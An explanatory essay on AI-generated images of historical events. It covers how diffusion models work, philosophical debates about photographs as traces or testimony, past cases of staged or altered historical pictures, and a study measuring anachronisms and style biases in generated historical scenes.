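# AI-Generated Imagery in Historical Storytelling: Authenticity, Trust and Detachment from Events

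## What is asked of a historical picture, and how is a generated one made?

A generated image is a still or moving picture that an AI model produces from a text prompt, another picture or both. Image generators reached the general public around 2022, and people soon began using them to depict history. They can imitate the look of almost any period and camera. *Why are "historical" AI videos so popular?* (2026), a fact check by the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW), collects examples from TikTok, YouTube and X, such as Pompeii before and during the eruption, animated scenes from the Second World War and fake surveillance footage of the Chernobyl disaster. Television documentary makers use the same tools. Defenders of the practice say it lets audiences see what documents only describe. Critics fear that viewers will mistake the pictures for records, and that people who have seen enough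 of them will stop believing in the real events or stop caring about them.

Suppose that a village burned one night in 1905 and two accounts survive. In a letter to her brother that week, a schoolteacher wrote that mounted men had set fire to the thatch after dark. Forty years later, a woman who was eight at the time dictated her memories, recalling the church bell and neighbours carrying bedding down to the river. Neither witness mentions what the riders wore, and nobody took a photograph. A filmmaker wants to tell the story and needs something to show on screen.

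### Five uses of a picture

If a photograph of the riders existed, a historian could use it as evidence of what happened or how something looked. It might settle whether they were soldiers. No picture of the riders made today, by any technique, can serve as evidence in this way, because its maker can put into it only what the maker already knows or supposes.

An illustration only helps the audience imagine something that another source establishes, as when the narrator reads the teacher's letter aloud while a thatched roof burns on screen. The maker of a reconstruction makes a stronger claim, to have followed the surviving sources, so anyone may ask which source supports the position of the river or the pitch of the roofs. When archaeologists at Pompeii used AI to picture a victim of the eruption, they worked from their own findings and, according to DW, presented the result as a scientific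 reconstruction.

Documentaries have also long relied on dramatisation, in which actors play out words and gestures that no source records. Some now use generated scenes for this. Warkus (2026), in *Wenn die Wahrheit egal ist*, a critique of German history programmes such as *Terra X*, describes a generated scene of a Boston tavern in December 1773, where men in capes and three-cornered hats drink by candlelight and plot against British rule. The scene looks plausible, but Warkus objects that such scenes reveal more about the imagery of popular culture than about the events. Independent artwork does not have to follow a historical source at all. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes an online community that makes photograph-like pictures of alternative histories, including a great Cascadia earthquake and tsunami in 2001 that never happened.

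The same picture can serve as fiction or as a claim about the past. People who know the game understand the earthquake pictures as fiction, but when somebody posts one elsewhere without its caption, it becomes a claim about what happened in 2001.

The riders' clothes are a problem for the filmmaker in nearly all of these uses. A letter can leave them out, but a photograph-like picture of men on horseback has to show them wearing something. Uniforms would suggest that the state was responsible, and farm coats that the neighbours were. No source supports either, so historians of the village would call the clothing an unattested detail, meaning something a picture shows without evidence from a source. The historian Jürgen Zimmerer told DW, "Every time a particular scene is visualized, it excludes other possible interpretations." An illustrator can avoid the problem by drawing silhouettes against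 the fire. Someone using a generator can also get silhouettes, but only by thinking to ask for them.

### From static to a picture

What an image generator does without specific instructions depends on how it works. Diffusion is the dominant method for turning text into images, according to *Latent Reasoning in Continuous Space for Unified Multimodal Models* (2026). Some other systems build an image piece by piece, predicting each piece from the ones before it, much as a chatbot predicts its next word. A few combine the two methods.

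To a computer a picture is a list of numbers, about 3.1 million of them for a colour image 1,024 pixels wide and 1,024 high, as Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, works out. In training, a program takes a picture together with its caption and mixes in random noise, sometimes a little and sometimes so much that only noise remains. The noisy version is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

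where $x_0$ is the original picture, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a number that falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level $t$ rises, typically over a thousand steps. A neural network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and the caption, and estimates the noise. The program compares that estimate with the noise it really added, takes the squared difference as the error, and adjusts the network a little to shrink it. Then it moves on to other pictures. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, learned from 5.8 billion online images, according to Malmö University's *AI produces stereotypical and anachronistic images when portraying the past*.

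Generation runs in the opposite direction and starts without a picture. The program draws a field of random numbers, which would look like television static on a screen, and gives it to the network with a prompt such as "mounted men set fire to a village at night, photograph, 1905". The network estimates the noise as if the static hid a picture matching the prompt. The program removes a little of the estimated noise, and the process repeats until a clean image remains. In Aboulalaâ's example, a model trained on 500 pictures of cats produces an image of a cat that never existed.

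At each step the program usually runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and exaggerates the difference between the two estimates. This ties the image more closely to the prompt but reduces variety somewhat, so a picture of a burning village in 1905 presumably drifts towards whatever is most typical of pictures with captions like that. Earlier models needed about five days on a single high-end graphics processor to produce 50,000 images. To reduce the computation, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, ran the image-generation process on a compressed version of the picture instead of its pixels.

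Running the same prompt twenty times with different starting noise gives the filmmaker twenty different pictures of a burning village. No step in training or generation compares these pictures with the village that burned, so the process provides no basis for preferring one over another, though the teacher's letter may give the filmmaker one.

The training pictures affect the result at least as much as the prompt does. In *Generative Style*, Elcott and Trombley (2024) gave three models the same prompt, "a photo of a farmer by Dorothea Lange". Lange photographed rural America in the 1930s for the Farm Security Administration, a government agency. A commercial web service returned an image that would suit a wine label, and the standard version of Stable Diffusion returned a generic Depression farmer. A version of Stable Diffusion that they had trained further on about a thousand of Lange's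 photographs returned pictures they call nearly indistinguishable from hers, down to the frayed hats and the visible edge of the film. In the village example, the look of 1905 therefore comes from whatever pictures in the training collection had similar captions. According to DW, such collections contain film scenes, digitised paintings and video games as well as historical photographs.

A photograph is a trace, a picture caused by the scene it shows. Light from the burning roof would have struck the plate in a camera. Film theorists call this link indexicality. Ervik (2023) observes in *Generative AI and the Collective Imaginary* that generators register neither light, as a camera does, nor brushstrokes, as a canvas does. Elcott and Trombley state bluntly that "AI cannot generate photographs." The training collection includes millions of photographs, each a trace of its own scene, but none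 of those scenes is the fire. Philosophers disagree about whether a picture needs such a link to be truthful.

This account fits newer systems less well. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that uses live web search when making an image. If an archive had put the teacher's letter online, such a system might find it and draw thatch instead of tiles. The image would then depend on a document about the event, as a careful painter's work does. It would still not be a trace of the event, and the search would turn up nothing about the riders' coats.

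A generator also does not normally leave a blank where knowledge runs out. In *On the Historical Gaze of Generative AI*, Stjernholm, Eriksson and Mohammadi Norén (2025) explored how Stable Diffusion depicts Scandinavia in the 1930s. One of their prompts requested a meeting of three famous Scandinavian writers that probably never took place, and the model returned generic images with blurred faces. "The model must deliver," Mohammadi Norén told Malmö University. *Synthetic History* (2025) found systematic errors about period and people across 30,000 generated images.

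### Text alone, a real first frame, an altered original

So far the village has been generated from text alone, with the model supplying every face and flame. Other creators begin with a real photograph and have the model continue it. DW examined a YouTube clip made with Google's video generator Veo from Joe Rosenthal's 1945 photograph of US troops raising the flag on Iwo Jima. The camera closes in on the soldiers and shows their faces as they gaze into the distance. Rosenthal's photograph hides most of those faces, so the clip shows real men with invented expressions. The Marine cameraman Bill Genaust filmed the raising from close to where Rosenthal stood, although DW says that no film of the moment exists. If a travelling photographer had taken a picture of the village's main street in 1902, the filmmaker could have the model continue it and show a real row of houses burning.

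Restoring, colouring or animating an archival picture can also introduce invented detail, although it looks more innocent because the aim is to keep the original and add to it. Rombach and colleagues list filling in missing areas, raising resolution and colouring among the tasks that diffusion models handle. Where a scratch has destroyed part of a face, the model fills the gap with features that fit, and a viewer cannot see where the photographic trace ends. Some people go much further. In *AI-Altered Family Photos*, a podcast episode, Taylor (2026) interviews the genealogist Jen Schaefer, who discovered that a stranger had used AI to alter her grandparents' photographs dramatically and had uploaded the results to Find a Grave, a website of burial records. A cousin researching the family would find the altered faces on a site that people use to look up facts. It is also getting easier to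 move from retouching to invention. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, users can change a picture's setting, style or composition while keeping more of its details.

### Authentic and accurate

The stranger's uploads were wrong in two ways that people tend to confuse in everyday speech: they did not show how the grandparents looked, and they were not what they seemed to be. Archivists call only the second a failure of authenticity. The *authenticity* entry in the glossary of InterPARES, a research project on digital records, defines it as the quality of a record "that is what it purports to be" and that nobody has tampered with or corrupted. The dictionary of the Society of American Archivists cites a similar definition. Heritage scholars use the word more broadly, and *Digital Cultural Heritage, AI, and Authenticity* (Stuhldreier, Axelsson and colleagues, 2026) calls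 it a contested concept that can include a community's emotional ties to its past. The archival sense is the useful one for pictures that might pass as records. In that sense, a picture is authentic if it is what its presenter says it is, whereas it is accurate if it matches how things were.

A picture can be authentic without being accurate, and the reverse is also possible. In 2023 two design students working with the Flickr Foundation used a generator to remake photographs from *The Family of Man*, a famous exhibition of 1955, and published the results openly as generated. One of the originals was Lewis Carroll's 1860 photograph of Alice Liddell. In the generated version, Alice has a lacquered face and a crown of what look like gerbera daisies, which, as Lewandowski points out in *Zombie Humanism, Generative AI Images, and Photography*, British growers did not cultivate until the 1890s.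 The picture is authentic because it is the generated image its makers say it is, but it is a very poor likeness of 1860. If somebody added one of the imitation Lange farmers to the Library of Congress files under her name, it would be a forgery, but it would contain few mistakes about hats, dust or the people who worked the land. It would be accurate only about the type of person, since that particular farmer never lived.

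Authenticity depends on what the presenter says about a picture, so a false caption can make a real photograph inauthentic. In 1992 Ron Haviv photographed a Serbian paramilitary kicking a murdered civilian in Bosnia. Lewandowski recounts that in 2014 the picture circulated on Facebook as a scene of Ukrainian soldiers in Crimea.

### Three questions about the burning village

The unease about generated history therefore covers several questions, and each needs its own kind of evidence. One is whether the picture is accurate. Historians can check that detail by detail against the sources, but nobody knows whether the riders' coats are right.

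Whether viewers take a generated picture for a record depends on the caption, the audience and the date of the scene. The historian Sebastian Kubon, in DW's *Spotting AI-generated 'historical' images* (2026), recommends asking whether anyone could have filmed it. Clips of Karl Marx lecturing on surplus value fail this test because Marx died twelve years before the Lumière brothers showed their cinematograph to the public, as the media scholar Roland Meyer notes in inside-it.ch's *Wie generative KI unser Bild der Geschichte verändert* (2026). The Chernobyl footage passes, and DW considers fakes from the age of the camera more dangerous for that reason. A village fire in 1905 also passes, and it is the sort of event that attracts forgers. Marina Amaral, an artist who colours old photographs, says in The Star's *Fake AI history photos cloud the past* (2024) that fakes often concern "moments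 that are poorly documented".

The remaining question is whether the picture detaches its viewers, meaning that they lose concern for the real people and events it refers to, or lose the sense that these were real. Laba, Roman and Parmelee's study of generated images of the war in Ukraine draws on one theory of how this might happen, desensitisation, which holds that repeated exposure to violent images dulls the response to them. A viewer can experience one loss without the other. Someone may cry at the burning village as people cry at films, without registering that it really burned, while someone who knows that it did may scroll past after seeing dozens of similar images that month. Even a clip that got every attested detail right and was clearly labelled as generated could leave viewers caring less about the girl by the river than her own few sentences would have.

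## Must a picture come from the event to tell the truth about it?

Nobody photographed the fire of 1905, so the filmmaker's pictures of it must come from somewhere else. Some philosophers think a picture's worth depends largely on whether it came from the event. Others reply that a paragraph in a history book does not come from the fire either, and readers judge the paragraph by whether its author had good grounds for writing it.

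### What stood in front of the lens

The best-known argument for the camera is in *Camera Lucida* (1980), the French critic Roland Barthes's book about grief. After his mother died, Barthes looked for her in the photographs in her apartment. The picture that mattered most to him shows her as a child in a winter garden. viz.'s *Roland Barthes' Camera* points out that he discusses it at length but does not reproduce it.

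Barthes argues that a painter can invent a subject, but a photographer needs a "necessarily real thing which has been placed before the lens". He concludes that a person looking at a photograph can never deny that the thing was there.

Barthes compares a photograph to a child pointing at something and saying only "there it is". The photograph of the girl in the winter garden assures him that she existed, but it does not tell a stranger who she was. A generated picture of neighbours carrying bedding to the river doesn't provide even that assurance. One of the faces might happen to match a woman who lived in the village, but nobody could learn from the picture that she had lived there.

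Barthes knew about trick photographs but set them aside as rare exceptions, which was easier to do in 1980 than it is now. He had been less confident earlier. *Herbé, Author of "Remembrance of Things Past"* describes a 1977 magazine interview in which Barthes undermined the photograph's "power of authentication", one of the central ideas of the later book.

The American philosopher Kendall Walton (1984), in *Transparent Pictures*, went further. He argued that a person looking at a snapshot of a dead ancestor literally sees the ancestor, much as a person looking through a telescope sees the moon. For Walton, seeing something means having a visual experience that depends on the thing itself, without anyone's beliefs about it coming in between. He called photographs "transparent" because they preserve this dependence, so people see through them to what was photographed. Drawings are not transparent,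 because they depend on what the artist believed was there.

The philosopher Edwin Martin objected that a footprint depends on a foot as mechanically as a photograph depends on its subject, yet nobody looking at a footprint sees a foot. Walton answered him in *Looking Again through Photographs*, but the original article already contained a test for such cases. In its example, a machine scans a scene and types out a description. Someone reading the printout might confuse "house" with "hearse" because the words look alike, whereas someone looking at the scene might confuse a house with a barn because the buildings look alike. Seeing preserves similarities between things, and the printout does not. A text-to-image generator starts from a description like the printout. Even if the schoolteacher herself had typed the prompt on the night of the fire, the image would depend on her words, and the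 program would use other pictures to fill in whatever she left out.

According to *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, Walton's proposal has not convinced many philosophers, although the intuition behind it is widespread. *Transparency and Two-Factor Photographic Appreciation* offers an explanation of why viewers feel in contact with a photographed person, without requiring that anyone actually see the dead.

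### Traces and testimony

The philosopher Gregory Currie drops the claim about seeing and keeps the claim about causes. In "Visible Traces" (1999), an essay that Carroll and Choi (2006) reprint in *Philosophy of Film and Motion Pictures*, he contrasts traces, such as photographs, footprints and death masks, with testimony, which covers paintings as well as written accounts. His argument comes down to this:

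1. What a photograph shows depends on what was in front of the camera. What a painting or a written account shows depends on what its maker believed was there.
2. A photographer can therefore record something without noticing it, and cannot record something that did not exist.
3. Painters and writers can depict things that never existed, by mistake or on purpose.
4. So a photograph can mislead people only through what they infer from it, while testimony can be false in itself.

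In Currie's example, a painter who hallucinates a pink elephant will paint the elephant, but a photographer with the same hallucination will be surprised to find that the print shows an empty room.

Photographs can still mislead people badly. Currie imagines a film crew during the fall of the Roman Empire who believe that barbarians have poisoned the water. They film people who really are sick, but their commentary wrongly blames the barbarians when the cause is lead in the pipes. Currie also doesn't think that documentaries are usually more reliable than books. He values a trace because it can hold information its maker never had. Investigators can study the film of President Kennedy's assassination frame by frame to learn how many shots were fired and from where, which they could not learn from a re-enactment.

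A generated picture fits neither category well. It is not a trace of the fire. The thatch is in it because the filmmaker read the letter and put the word in the prompt, and in that respect the picture passes on a belief, as a painting would. But the horses' harness is there because of patterns in the training pictures, and perhaps nobody had any belief about it.

Currie allows for something between trace and testimony, which he calls simulation. A detective who suspects that a murderer fired from the conservatory can fire a shot there, run to the library and find out whether the murderer had time to do the same. The result may surprise the detective, and it is informative as long as the test works the way the original events did. Generated pictures also surprise their makers, but a network that removes noise from static does not go through anything like the steps by which a village burns,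 so a surprising output is not evidence of what happened in 1905.

On this account, a generated scene cannot serve as evidence of the fire. Whether it can serve as an illustration is less clear. Currie defines a documentary, roughly, as a film that makes a factual claim through a story and supports it mostly with traces of the things the story is about. He counts *Night Mail*, a 1936 British film about the postal train, as a documentary, but he calls its mail-sorting scenes fakes because they were filmed in a studio. A television programme about Napoleon is a harder case, since it can show only experts, drawings and models of battlefields. He concludes that, strictly, it is a documentary about the experts, drawings and models, from which viewers can learn about Napoleon.

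By the same reasoning, the filmmaker could include a minute of generated fire if the rest of the film showed the letter, the river and the village today. A film made entirely of generated scenes would not qualify, no matter how well researched it was.

### What the maker vouches for

Many people find that verdict too strict. Television listings call programmes about dinosaurs documentaries, though they contain no footage of dinosaurs. *Identifying Documentary* describes a film that uses footage of Hitler speaking in Munich in 1935 to represent a speech in Berlin in 1934. A viewer who found out would still call the film a documentary, unless it had claimed that the footage came from Berlin. If the film's status depends on that claim, perhaps a documentary doesn't need a trace of the event it represents.

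The philosopher Noël Carroll had built a definition on that idea in 1997. He calls documentaries "films of presumptive assertion", meaning that the audience presumes the filmmaker to be asserting what the film presents. Applied to the question of truthfulness, Carroll's argument runs as follows:

1. Filmmakers let audiences know, through listings, publicity and credits, whether to imagine a film's content or to believe it.
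2. Those who ask for belief commit themselves to the truth or plausibility of that content, and to the standards of evidence that suit the subject.
3. They can make this commitment with any sort of picture, including drawings, models and actors.
4. So whether such a film is truthful depends on whether its makers' assertions are true and well supported, and not on how its pictures came about.

Carroll's main example is *Nautilus*, a History Channel film about submarines. While the narrator describes the sinking of the cruiser HMS *Cressy* in the First World War, new colour footage shows a sailor's cap drifting to the bottom of the sea. Viewers don't suppose that a camera was at the sinking. The filmmaker asserts that a German submarine sank the *Cressy*, and the cap helps the audience take that in. Carroll says that such a film could consist entirely of computer-generated imagery. A generated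 fire over the teacher's letter would be acceptable for the same reason, if the letter supports everything the filmmaker uses the image to assert.

This is the best case for generated illustration, but it permits less than it seems to, because Carroll also describes a more specific promise, that an image was photographed from the source the film names or implies. When a nature film shows a tree while the narrator talks about the Amazon, a viewer may take the tree to be in the Amazon and not in a Brooklyn botanical garden. Someone who presents a generated image of a fire as a photograph of it makes a false assertion, even if every detail happens to be right. So Carroll and Currie reach the same result about using generated scenes as evidence, though they start from different points.

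They disagree about what a picture asserts when nobody says anything. Some documentaries have no narrator. In *Dont Look Back* (1967), for example, D. A. Pennebaker follows Bob Dylan on tour. The film theorist Carl Plantinga argues in *What a documentary is, after all* (2005) that the maker of such a film still asserts that the pictures and sounds give a fair idea of how the subject looked or sounded. Audiences expect what Plantinga calls "an assertedly veridical representation", a phrase Baumann (2025) quotes in *Forms of Truth Telling*.

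The argument is that audiences expect a documentary to be reliable about its subject, and filmmakers know this, so by presenting footage as documentary they vouch for how things looked as well as for the facts in the commentary. An uncaptioned, photorealistic scene of the village fire may therefore commit the filmmaker to how the riders looked, even if the filmmaker meant to assert only that riders came. Plantinga would not ban the scene. He accepted actors in a documentary if "quality research" lay behind what they wore, said and did, and a generated scene could meet that condition where there is evidence for those details.

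Terrone (2020) argues in *Documentaries, Docudramas, and Perceptual Beliefs* that a docudrama, which retells real events with actors, differs from a documentary even if its makers assert only true things. Viewers of a black-and-white film know to discount the lack of colour, so they do not conclude that the world was grey. They can also discount music and titles, but they cannot separate an actor's contribution from the real person in the same way. In Terrone's example of an honest re-enactment, which resembles Carroll's, viewers can tell that a sailor's cap is sinking in a water tank. They form true beliefs about the cap and the tank, and through them beliefs about the lost battleship. If the filmmaker hides the tank, they form false beliefs about the battleship's last moments.

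A generated cap was never filmed in a tank, so there is no real cap for a viewer to form a belief about. A viewer who knows how the image was made can still use it as a prop for thinking about the ship, as people use drawings. In the village scene, the attested thatch and the invented coats have the same texture and light, so a viewer can't discount only the coats. This seems to be a stronger objection to generated illustration than the fact that it is not a trace. A filmmaker can partly meet it by saying on screen what the sources support.

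### Written history is also made

The historian Hayden White would have questioned why only pictures are faulted for what they invent. In *Historiography and Historiophoty*, White (1988) coined the word *historiophoty* for the representation of history in images and film, as a counterpart to historiography, its representation in writing. He was responding to *History in images/history in words*, an essay by the historian Robert Rosenstone (1988), who had seen two of his own books turned into films and disliked what happened to the history.

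White argues that a written history never mirrors the past, because historians select, condense, and turn events into facts by choosing how to describe them. Filmmakers, he adds, do the same in another medium. Historians do not conclude that written history is false because somebody composed it, so they cannot dismiss filmed history for that reason either.

White tests this on a sequence Rosenstone had described in John Huston's war documentary *Battle of San Pietro* (1945). A gun fires, and in the next shot a shell explodes. No camera could have followed the shell, so the editor joined two separate events into one. Rosenstone says that documentaries create their "truths" in this way rather than reflect them. White replies that the sequence is true as a type. It represents what such guns did in that war, and calling it false would impose a standard that no written history could meet. Similarly,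 the railway conductor who pushes the young Gandhi off a train in Richard Attenborough's film *Gandhi* need not resemble the real conductor, as long as a man in that role, in that society, did that kind of thing.

This is an attractive defence for the burning village, because nobody knows the riders' faces and the filmmaker could say that the scene shows the type of event described in the letter. But for White, the truth of a type depends on how likely such an event was "at specific times and places". A generator's typical rider is based on captions and pictures gathered from everywhere, so a rider who is typical of the training collection may be very untypical of that district in 1905.

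The other difficulty is that White concedes in his own essay that some information about the past can come only from images, and that without them there is a limit to what historians can legitimately assert about how things looked. The teacher's letter supports the claim that mounted men set fire to the thatch, but it does not take anyone past that limit.

White argues convincingly that writing, like pictures, can claim too much. He says the sentence "The sniper's bullet fired from a nearby warehouse struck President Kennedy in the head" seems precise, but the writer has inferred the cause from the effect, and film of the event doesn't remove the uncertainty. Writers can, however, leave details out, as the teacher did when she stopped before she got to the riders' clothes. But Currie points out that a film of a man has to give him a face, a voice and a way of walking.

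White did not think that film had to copy the textbook. The philosopher Ian Jarvie had asked how a film could ever include footnotes or answer its critics, and White replied that nothing prevents a filmmaker from doing so. But he also wrote that how to test images depends on the claims people make for them as evidence. *Historiophoty* therefore supports illustration but does not justify an invented record.

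### Three pictures that misled people

Filmmakers and publishers were passing off invented scenes as records long before image generators existed, and three cases put these arguments under some strain.

In August 1916 British cinemas began showing *The Battle of the Somme*, a long documentary by the official cameramen Geoffrey Malins and John McDowell. The offensive had begun on 1 July and was still going on. People bought around 20 million tickets within about six weeks. In the best-known sequence soldiers climb out of a trench to attack, and one of them slides back down as if shot. Viewers believed they were watching men die in the opening assault.

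Historians now think the cameramen staged the sequence, probably at a training school behind the lines. Roger Smither of the Imperial War Museum, which holds the film, pointed out that the trench is too shallow for the front line, the men carry too little equipment, and a cameraman in that position would have been exposed to enemy fire. Most of the rest of the film is genuine.

The shots are traces, but of soldiers acting in a practice trench. That did not protect audiences in 1916 from being deceived, though it helped Smither a great deal in detecting the staging, because the camera had recorded what the people staging the scene forgot to hide. White's defence also has some force here, because more than 19,000 British soldiers died on the first day, many of them just after leaving their trenches. The sequence is true to the kind of event it shows, but it deceived viewers about the particular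 men on the screen, which the filmmakers could have prevented with a title card.

The Winter Palace case is worse for White. On 7 November 1920, the third anniversary of the Bolshevik seizure of power, the director Nikolai Evreinov re-enacted the storming of the palace in Petrograd with thousands of performers before a huge crowd. Soviet and foreign books later printed a photograph of this production as a picture of the real event of 1917.

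Around the centenary of the revolution, the researchers Inke Arns, Igor Chubarov and Sylvia Sasse traced how a picture of a theatre production had come to be treated as a historical document. They could compare the published picture with other records of the production, and showed that retouchers had removed the spectators and the director's tower.

People who saw it in a schoolbook were also misled about the type of event. The 1917 takeover was a rather confused affair at night. Insurgents got in largely through side entrances, few people died, and there was no great charge across the square. For Carroll, the fault lies in the caption, which made a false assertion about a real photograph. By Currie's distinction, the retouchers also tampered with the photograph itself, which they had to do because the camera had recorded an audience.

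The pictures in the last case began as genuine records. At Tuol Sleng, a prison in Phnom Penh, the Khmer Rouge photographed thousands of people on arrival and then killed nearly all of them. In April 2021 the magazine *Vice* published an interview with Matt Loughrey, an Irish artist who had digitally coloured some of the portraits. Several of the prisoners in his versions were smiling. Loughrey said the women tended to smile more than the men, which he attributed to nerves.

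Readers who knew the originals noticed that the smiles had been added. The photojournalist John Vink was among those who posted the two versions side by side. Cambodia's culture ministry demanded that the pictures be taken down, and *Vice* withdrew the article within days, saying that Loughrey had manipulated the photographs beyond colouring them.

The magazine's own editors were misled, as were readers, who had been given an explanation for expressions the prisoners never wore. On Currie's account, the damage was that the eyes and clothes were still traces of a prisoner facing the guards' camera but the mouth no longer was, and nothing in the picture marked the boundary. On Carroll's account, the offence was calling the pictures "colourised", which amounted to telling readers that only the colour was new.

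Researchers and readers exposed all three deceptions by comparing them with something real. Smither used details of an actual trench and knowledge of what the front looked like, and the others used other versions of the photographs. The philosophers' definitions alone would not have been enough. Nobody can check a claim about how something looked unless traces of it exist somewhere.

### What changes when a program makes the picture

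Evreinov needed a city square and thousands of people, and Malins needed soldiers and a trench. Today one person with a prompt can make a scene of either kind in minutes, along with twenty variants. This mostly changes who can make such scenes and how often. It also changes how a picture can be checked, because a wholly generated image has no unretouched print in an archive and no practice trench where it was filmed.

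The low cost also has a benefit. When Rosenstone was writing narration for *The Good Fight* (1984), a documentary about American volunteers in the Spanish Civil War, he wanted to include the question of Stalinist terror in their ranks. The directors refused, partly because they could find no pictures for it. Rosenstone calls this the tyranny of "the necessary image", which excludes whatever part of the past nobody photographed. With an image generator, missing pictures are a weaker reason to leave something out. A film could include the village fire alongside better-documented events, and a defender can fairly say that omitting it would distort history more than an openly invented picture does.

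A woodcut of the fire could hardly pass for a record, but a generated picture can have the grain and blur of a press photograph even though no camera recorded any fire. *Digital Fabrication and its Meanings for Photography and Film* argues that photography still shapes what films mean to people even when filmmakers no longer use a camera. If that is right, viewers will give such a picture some of the trust that Barthes described, and will take it to make Plantinga's unspoken assertion about how things looked. Experiments are needed to show whether they do.

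Filling gaps is nothing new. Painters invented the faces of people at battles they never saw, and costume departments have dressed medieval peasants on very thin evidence. Currie himself writes of *All the President's Men*, a film about the reporters who uncovered the Watergate scandal, that "each morsel of assertion is thickly coated with fictional detail." Yet hardly anybody left the cinema believing that the reporter Bob Woodward looked like Robert Redford, because audiences know what actors are. Invented detail does not make a film dishonest, and people can handle a great deal of it when they recognise the convention. Generated scenes may acquire such a convention in time, but at present a viewer who sees an unfamiliar rider has no similar cue that the face is invented.

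Another question is who chose the picture's details. Currie says a painter cannot represent an object that she did not see and did not intend to represent. He uses this to distinguish photographs from other pictures, since a photographer can record a thing without having any concept of it. By that test, generated pictures belong with photographs. A filmmaker who has never heard of a martingale, a strap that keeps a horse from throwing up its head, can generate a horse wearing one. But the generated strap is there neither because a horse wore it, as in a photograph, nor because somebody thought it belonged, as in a painting.

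A defender can reply that film sets have accidents too, such as an extra's modern boots, and that the director takes responsibility for them by approving the shot. Carroll's account supports this, because it makes filmmakers answerable for what they assert, whatever tool they used. The reply works for details that somebody notices and can look up, and a historian of dress or harness could check a chosen frame much as an adviser checks costumes. But it doesn't work for the riders' coats, because no adviser can look them up.

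## How accurately do image generators depict the past?

Tests of accuracy mostly use ordinary scenes because nobody can check a detail like the riders' coats. In an ordinary scene, people can at least agree on what would be wrong, such as a smartphone in the 1950s, whoever is pictured.

### Thirty thousand pictures of ordinary life

One of the fullest tests is HistVis, the image collection that Maria-Teresa De Rosa Palmini and Eva Cetinić built at the University of Zurich for *Synthetic History*. They combined 100 activities common to most eras, such as praying, ploughing a field or ironing clothes, with ten periods: the five centuries from the 17th to the 21st, and the 1910s, 1930s, 1950s, 1970s and 1990s. A typical prompt was "A person ironing clothes in the 18th century". Three open models, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and FLUX.1 Schnell, each made ten pictures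 per prompt, or 30,000 in all. The prompts are deliberately vague and only the date changes between versions, so consistent differences between periods come from what the model associates with the date.

The researchers looked at style before they looked for mistakes. The prompts do not mention a medium, so a model could respond with a painting, an engraving or something that looks like a photograph. A classifier sorted the pictures into drawings, engravings, illustrations, paintings, colour photographs and monochrome photographs. The Visual Style Dominance score is the share of a model's pictures that fall into its commonest style for a period:

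$$\mathrm{VSD}(m,t) = \max_s P_m(s \mid t)$$

Here $P_m(s \mid t)$ is the proportion of model $m$'s pictures for period $t$ that have style $s$. The score would be about 0.17 if a model's pictures were spread evenly over the six styles, and 1 if they all had the same style.

| Period | SDXL | SD3 | FLUX.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17th century | 0.93 engraving | 0.86 painting | 0.88 painting |
| 19th century | 0.61 engraving | 0.64 painting | 0.58 painting |
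| 1910s | 0.73 monochrome | 0.82 monochrome | 0.75 monochrome |
| 1950s | 0.66 monochrome | 0.54 monochrome | 0.50 monochrome |
| 1990s | 0.50 illustration | 0.96 colour photograph | 0.95 colour photograph |

Generated images of the past change medium at roughly the same time as surviving pictures do. FLUX.1's images of the 1950s, when photography was moving from monochrome to colour, are split almost evenly between the two.

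Showing a 17th-century kitchen as an engraving is not a factual error, but the models' habit of matching the medium to the period is hard to break. When the researchers asked SDXL for "a photorealistic image" and told it to avoid black and white, its 17th-century pictures were still mostly engravings, with a score of 0.83, and its 1930s pictures changed from monochrome to painting rather than colour photography. If someone asks one of these models for a village fire in 1905 without naming a medium, there is a good chance the image will resemble an old black-and-white photograph. Records of the time do look like that, although the thatch and flames were as colourful as they would be now, and this is also the look most likely to make a viewer think of an archive.

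### Headphones in the 18th century

The researchers built a two-stage detector to find objects from the wrong period. First, GPT-4o, a language model, reads only the prompt and lists things that might wrongly appear in the picture, about nine per prompt, with a yes-or-no question for each. For a person listening to music in the 19th century, one question is whether the person is using headphones or a smartphone. Then three models that can interpret images (GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5-VL) answer the questions for each picture, and the detector uses the majority answer.

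The detector found at least one anachronism in 15% of SD3's pictures of the 17th and 18th centuries, just over 20% of those of the 19th, and 25% of those of the 1930s. The rate for FLUX.1 was 12 to 13% for every century, and SDXL's was mostly below 5%. The anachronisms included headphones in the 18th century and a laptop in the 1930s. Every 17th-century SD3 picture that the detector checked for modern ironing equipment contained it. Presumably most training pictures with "ironing" in the caption show a modern iron, and including "17th century" in the prompt was not enough to change what SD3 drew. SDXL's rate may be low partly because it produced engravings, and old engravings do not show modern objects.

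These percentages are rough. To check the detector, the researchers showed 1,800 of SD3's pictures to people on a crowdsourcing site and kept 2,040 answers from 234 participants who had passed control questions. The detector agreed with the majority answer 75% of the time, more often than any of its three judges alone. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the participants said yes. If they had found anachronisms in only a quarter of the pictures, a detector that always answered no would also have agreed 75% of the time. The participants were not historians, and were probably more likely to notice a smartphone than a bonnet thirty years out of date. The detector also misses some anachronisms because it searches only for those GPT-4o suggested.

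In *AnachroBench*, Park, Lim and colleagues (2026) found a different weakness in the same three judges. They inserted modern objects into 1,600 real photographs taken between 1870 and 1929, then asked image-reading models whether the object was there and whether the scene fitted the stated country and period. Many models identified the object but still accepted the scene. When the models had correctly identified the object, GPT-4o rejected the scene 73.8% of the time, Qwen2.5-VL 35.3% and Llama 3.2 22.8%, compared with 88.9% for human evaluators. Traffic cones were especially easy for models to identify but hard for them to date. HistVis asked an easier question, because it named the object and asked only whether it was in the picture. The weakness probably matters more for its questions about "modern clothing", where a judge has to date what it sees.

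### Who is in the picture

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić also tested whether the people in the images had a plausible mix of genders and races. A face classifier estimated the gender and race of each face, GPT-4o estimated a plausible mix for the activity and period, and the researchers calculated the difference. For example, if GPT-4o estimated that 80% of cooks in some century were women, but only 50% of the generated cooks were, women would count as underrepresented by 30 percentage points.

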